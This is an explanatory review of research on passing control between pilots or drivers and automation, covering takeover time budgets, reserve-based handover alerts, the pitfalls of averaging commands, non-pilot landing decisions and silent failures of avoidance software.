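| **Time to spare** | **14** | **5** | **−13** |

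The pilot with the chart is 13 seconds too late. If a clear explanation cut the time she needs to understand the problem from 20 seconds to eight, she would still be one second late. If the warning came 15 seconds earlier but without an explanation, she would have two seconds to spare. With both improvements, she would have 14 seconds to spare.

Average times can be misleading because a few pilots may take much longer than the rest. Suppose half of pilots complete the four steps in less than 20 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a long upper tail. With a moderate spread (0.5 on the logarithmic scale), the average is about 23 seconds. About a third of pilots would miss a time limit of 25 seconds, even though it is longer than the average. For 95 per cent to finish in time, the designer would need to allow about 46 seconds.

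Takeover times in cars vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation, cites an earlier analysis in which the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Takeover times tend to have a long upper tail, so Liang and colleagues warn against basing a time budget on the average.

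These figures are not suitable for cockpit design. The review measures the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. By a similar measure, the pilot of flight 447 took over quickly, moving the stick within ten seconds, but his inputs made the situation worse. A driver can often see the hazard through the windscreen, whereas a pilot may have to work it out from conflicting instruments. A car can also slow down while it waits for the driver, but an aircraft that slows too much will stall.

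Even on the road, drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time, and they then tend to drive better, so a fast takeover may mean that the driver was rushed. Liang and colleagues also found that too much notice can do harm, partly because a driver who sees no problem may treat the request as a false alarm. They recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. To do this in a cockpit, software would have to estimate the pilot's readiness, which is as hard to measure as the incapacity that Autoland tries to detect.

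### Passing control after a severe fault

A bird strike or a damaged control surface can change how the aircraft flies without warning. The autopilot may keep working but control the aircraft badly. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two ways to divide the work after such a fault. In the first, the pilot takes over, and in the second, the autopilot keeps flying while the pilot adjusts how it does so.

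Both methods depend on how much control the aircraft has left. Each control surface can move only so far, so its remaining reserve is:

*reserve = 1 − size of command / largest possible command*

If the largest possible command is 3 units and the autopilot is using 2.25, the reserve is 0.25 of the maximum. When the reserve reaches zero, the control surface is at its limit and the autopilot cannot respond to anything further.

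In the first method, the software measures how fast the reserve usually changes and cues a takeover when the rate is more than three standard deviations from the average. For the severe fault in the experiment, the average was 0.028 per second and the standard deviation was 0.038. After some smoothing, a rate below −0.086 or above 0.142 would set off the alert.

Eraslan and colleagues tested a handover with fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot, using a joystick and a screen. Participants had to keep a ball representing the aircraft's nose inside a moving circle. The autopilot flew first. Fifty seconds into the test, a fault made the simulated aircraft slower to respond, and a sound told the participant to take over. The researchers varied the delay before the sound.

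| Timing of the alert | Delay after the fault | Average tracking error | Increase in error just after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | None given | 478 | Not reported |
| Immediate | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Abnormal change in reserve | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

People tracked the circle better than the failing autopilot did, even when the alert came late. The small difference in tracking error between the immediate and reserve-based alerts was not significant, but the reserve-based alert produced the smoothest transition. When three people faced a milder fault, the reserve-based alert had no clear advantage in smoothness.

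The smoothness measure compares tracking error in the ten seconds before and after the fault, not the transfer. With the late alert, the autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault, so much of the increase in error could have come from the failing autopilot rather than from a clumsy takeover.

The experimenters calculated when to sound the alert, so participants did not have to detect the change in reserve. Participants were expecting the alert and responded in about one second. The experiment therefore supports carefully timing alerts for people who are prepared for them, but it does not show that a pilot could notice the falling reserve unaided or recover as well after being startled.

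A large reserve can mean that an autopilot is doing too little. The failing autopilot had more reserve than any of the human participants because it was not using the controls effectively. A cockpit display that showed only the reserve could make such an autopilot appear to be working well.

### Letting the autopilot keep flying

In the second method, the autopilot keeps control and the pilot chooses how hard it may push the damaged aircraft. If the autopilot requests more than 2.25 of the available 3 units, the software reduces the request:

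*command sent = (request + μ × 2.25) / (1 + μ)*

The pilot sets *μ* with a lever. If the autopilot commands 3.25 units, a *μ* of 1 reduces this to 2.75, and a *μ* of 9 reduces it to 2.35. A higher setting leaves more reserve for the next problem, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely.

Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16. One fault cut the effect of the controls to 20 per cent of normal, and a second cut it to 15 per cent. The aircraft followed its path better when people chose *μ* than when any of three autopilots flew alone. The reserve averaged at least 1.16 times the target with people choosing, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the autopilots. Two of the autopilots failed to cope with the second fault.

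This method avoids handing a damaged aircraft to someone who has only been watching. But the comparison favored the human participants. One autopilot used a fixed *μ* of 50, outside the range of 1 to 20 available to participants. Participants had also learned in training which settings worked well for single faults. An autopilot given those settings might have done as well, although the best setting changed when faults occurred together.

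The pilot's job could also be harder in a real cockpit. The crew of Asiana 214 misunderstood a mode that their displays showed as a word, and *μ* is more abstract. Eraslan and colleagues did not compare their two methods with each other. They describe the results as a first step and call for larger studies with better simulators and more experienced pilots.

### Why averaging can be unsafe

A third approach lets the person and the software fly at the same time. Both may move the same stick, so that the pilot feels the software's inputs and the software measures the pilot's. Alternatively, a computer may take a weighted average of their commands, as Guardrails does. Engineers call this averaging *linear blending*.

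Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that taking a weighted average of the pilot's and the software's commands can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose an aircraft is heading for a radio mast, and the pilot commands a 20-degree turn to the left while the software commands a 20-degree turn to the right. Either turn would be safe, but with equal weights they cancel out and the aircraft flies into the mast. Giving the software 60 per cent of the weight produces a turn of only 4 degrees to the right, which may still be too little.

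Trautman traces the problem to blending the one thing the person seems most likely to do with the one thing the software prefers. His alternative considers several possible routes for each and chooses the most probable combination. Suppose the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the pilot wants to go left and a 30 per cent chance that she wants to go right. It gives its own routes 60 per cent for right and 40 per cent for left. If the two must pass the mast on the same side, the scores are:

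- Left: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- Right: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The aircraft goes left. The software gives up its first choice because its second is nearly as good and agrees with the pilot.

A simpler fix is to keep linear blending and ignore any human command that looks unsafe. This would protect a car whose startled driver looks up from a book and jerks the wheel. But it would also reject sound commands based on information the software lacks. Trautman gives the example of a robot in a crowded hallway whose operator hears that a lift is about to arrive. The operator tells the robot to go straight ahead because the crowd will soon clear. The software detects only the people in the way, so it ignores the command and steers to the side, where the crowd traps the robot.

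The mast example shows that averaging can fail, but not that every form of blending will. Guardrails avoids this failure by giving its backup full control as the safety margin runs out. The evidence for Trautman's alternative is weaker. He supports it with thought experiments and mathematical results, but in those results a command is best only according to the software's model of the pilot and the surroundings. Nobody knows the true probabilities in advance, so the software has to approximate them.

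Pilots might also find his method hard to predict. A small change in the estimated probabilities could switch the aircraft from the left route to the right even though the pilot hadn't moved her hand. In the example, this would happen if the estimated chance that she wanted to go left fell below 60 per cent. The software would then need to show her which route it had chosen and why.

### Dividing the work with someone who cannot fly

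All these designs are harder to use when the person aboard has no pilot training, because the software cannot safely hand that person the flying. Dorneich and colleagues instead had the software fly the vehicle while the operator decided whether the landing site was safe.

They tested this in a simulator with six people from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, none of whom had flight training. Each person made 16 approaches under each of three arrangements. In one, the person did everything. In another, the software did everything and the person could not intervene. In the third, the software flew and the person decided whether to land. Half the landing sites were clear, a quarter had an obstacle and a quarter had unsafe ground, such as a marsh.

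| | Person alone | Software alone | Software flies, person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions to land or abort | 1.0% | 37.9% | 3.2% |
| Average distance from target | 11.7 m | 1.6 m | 1.4 m |
| Average time to land | 94 seconds | 66 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Workload (out of 60) | 21.4 | 8.6 | 6.3 |

The combined arrangement was about as accurate as the software and made almost as few wrong decisions as the person alone. Participants rated it safest, at 4.5 out of 5, but the difference from flying alone was not significant.

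The experimenters largely determined the software's error rate. Its sensors could not detect soft ground, so it was wrong on all four unsafe surfaces, and the experimenters planted two more mistakes, making six errors in 16 approaches (37.5 per cent). The useful result is therefore how well people caught the errors, not how often the software made them. There were only six participants, all from a robotics institute, so it is uncertain how well other people would do.

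At clear sites, participants working alone decided about 150 metres away, but with the software's advice they waited until they were about 65 metres away. At the vehicle's nominal speed of 50 kilometres per hour, they were then about five seconds from the site instead of 11. When the software missed an obstacle, three of the six participants aborted at once. The other three first waited for a warning that never came. They still aborted in time, but the wait left them less time to act.

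### When the software's protection fails silently

Non-pilots may also have to watch the software while doing another demanding job. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues asked 28 people to act as intelligence analysts aboard a simulated surveillance aircraft. The participants had to identify ships along a coast while automated pilot software flew the aircraft. Enemy ships could damage the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

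The researchers compared two versions of the software, each with a light and a heavy workload for the analyst. The basic version followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to redirect it around enemy ships. The other version used a route planner and the control barrier condition to avoid the ships by itself.

Damage was low under both versions when there were few ships. When there were many, automatic avoidance reduced damage, though missions took longer. It also made results more consistent, with the middle half of participants' scores spanning 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.163 for the basic version.

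Automatic avoidance may have left the analysts less aware of their surroundings. Under the heavy workload, 70.3 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation when using the basic version, but only 44.4 per cent did with automatic avoidance. However, the first question was how many red targets had appeared, and the second was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second may have been harder, so the result is weak evidence that the software caused the difference.

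The danger was clearer when the avoidance software failed. When several ships closed in, sometimes no command would keep the aircraft away from all of them. The software then kept flying the aircraft into weapons range without warning the analyst, and the aircraft took damage if participants did not redirect it themselves.

This was worse than a sudden disconnection because the analyst got no warning that the protection had stopped. An alert would have been easy to add, since the software can detect that it has found no safe command, but by then the analyst may have little time to act. It would be better to alert the analyst while a few safe routes remained, which would require the kind of prediction that Wiehr and colleagues want from a planner.

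Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the control station more under the heavy workload, but they did not become more aware of the situation. Several complained that the software ignored their instructions to turn. The aircraft was turning, but the display showed a straight line to the next point instead of the curve the aircraft would have to fly. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curve, which would immediately confirm to the analyst that the software had accepted the command.

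They also propose software that uses sensors to estimate how engaged the analyst is and adjusts the aircraft's speed and manoeuvres to match. Slowing down would lengthen the time budget without demanding more attention. An aircraft five nautical miles from a ship's weapons range would reach it in 90 seconds at 200 knots and in two minutes at 150 knots. The lower speed would have to stay safely above stall speed, and an enemy ship moving towards the aircraft would use up some of the extra time.
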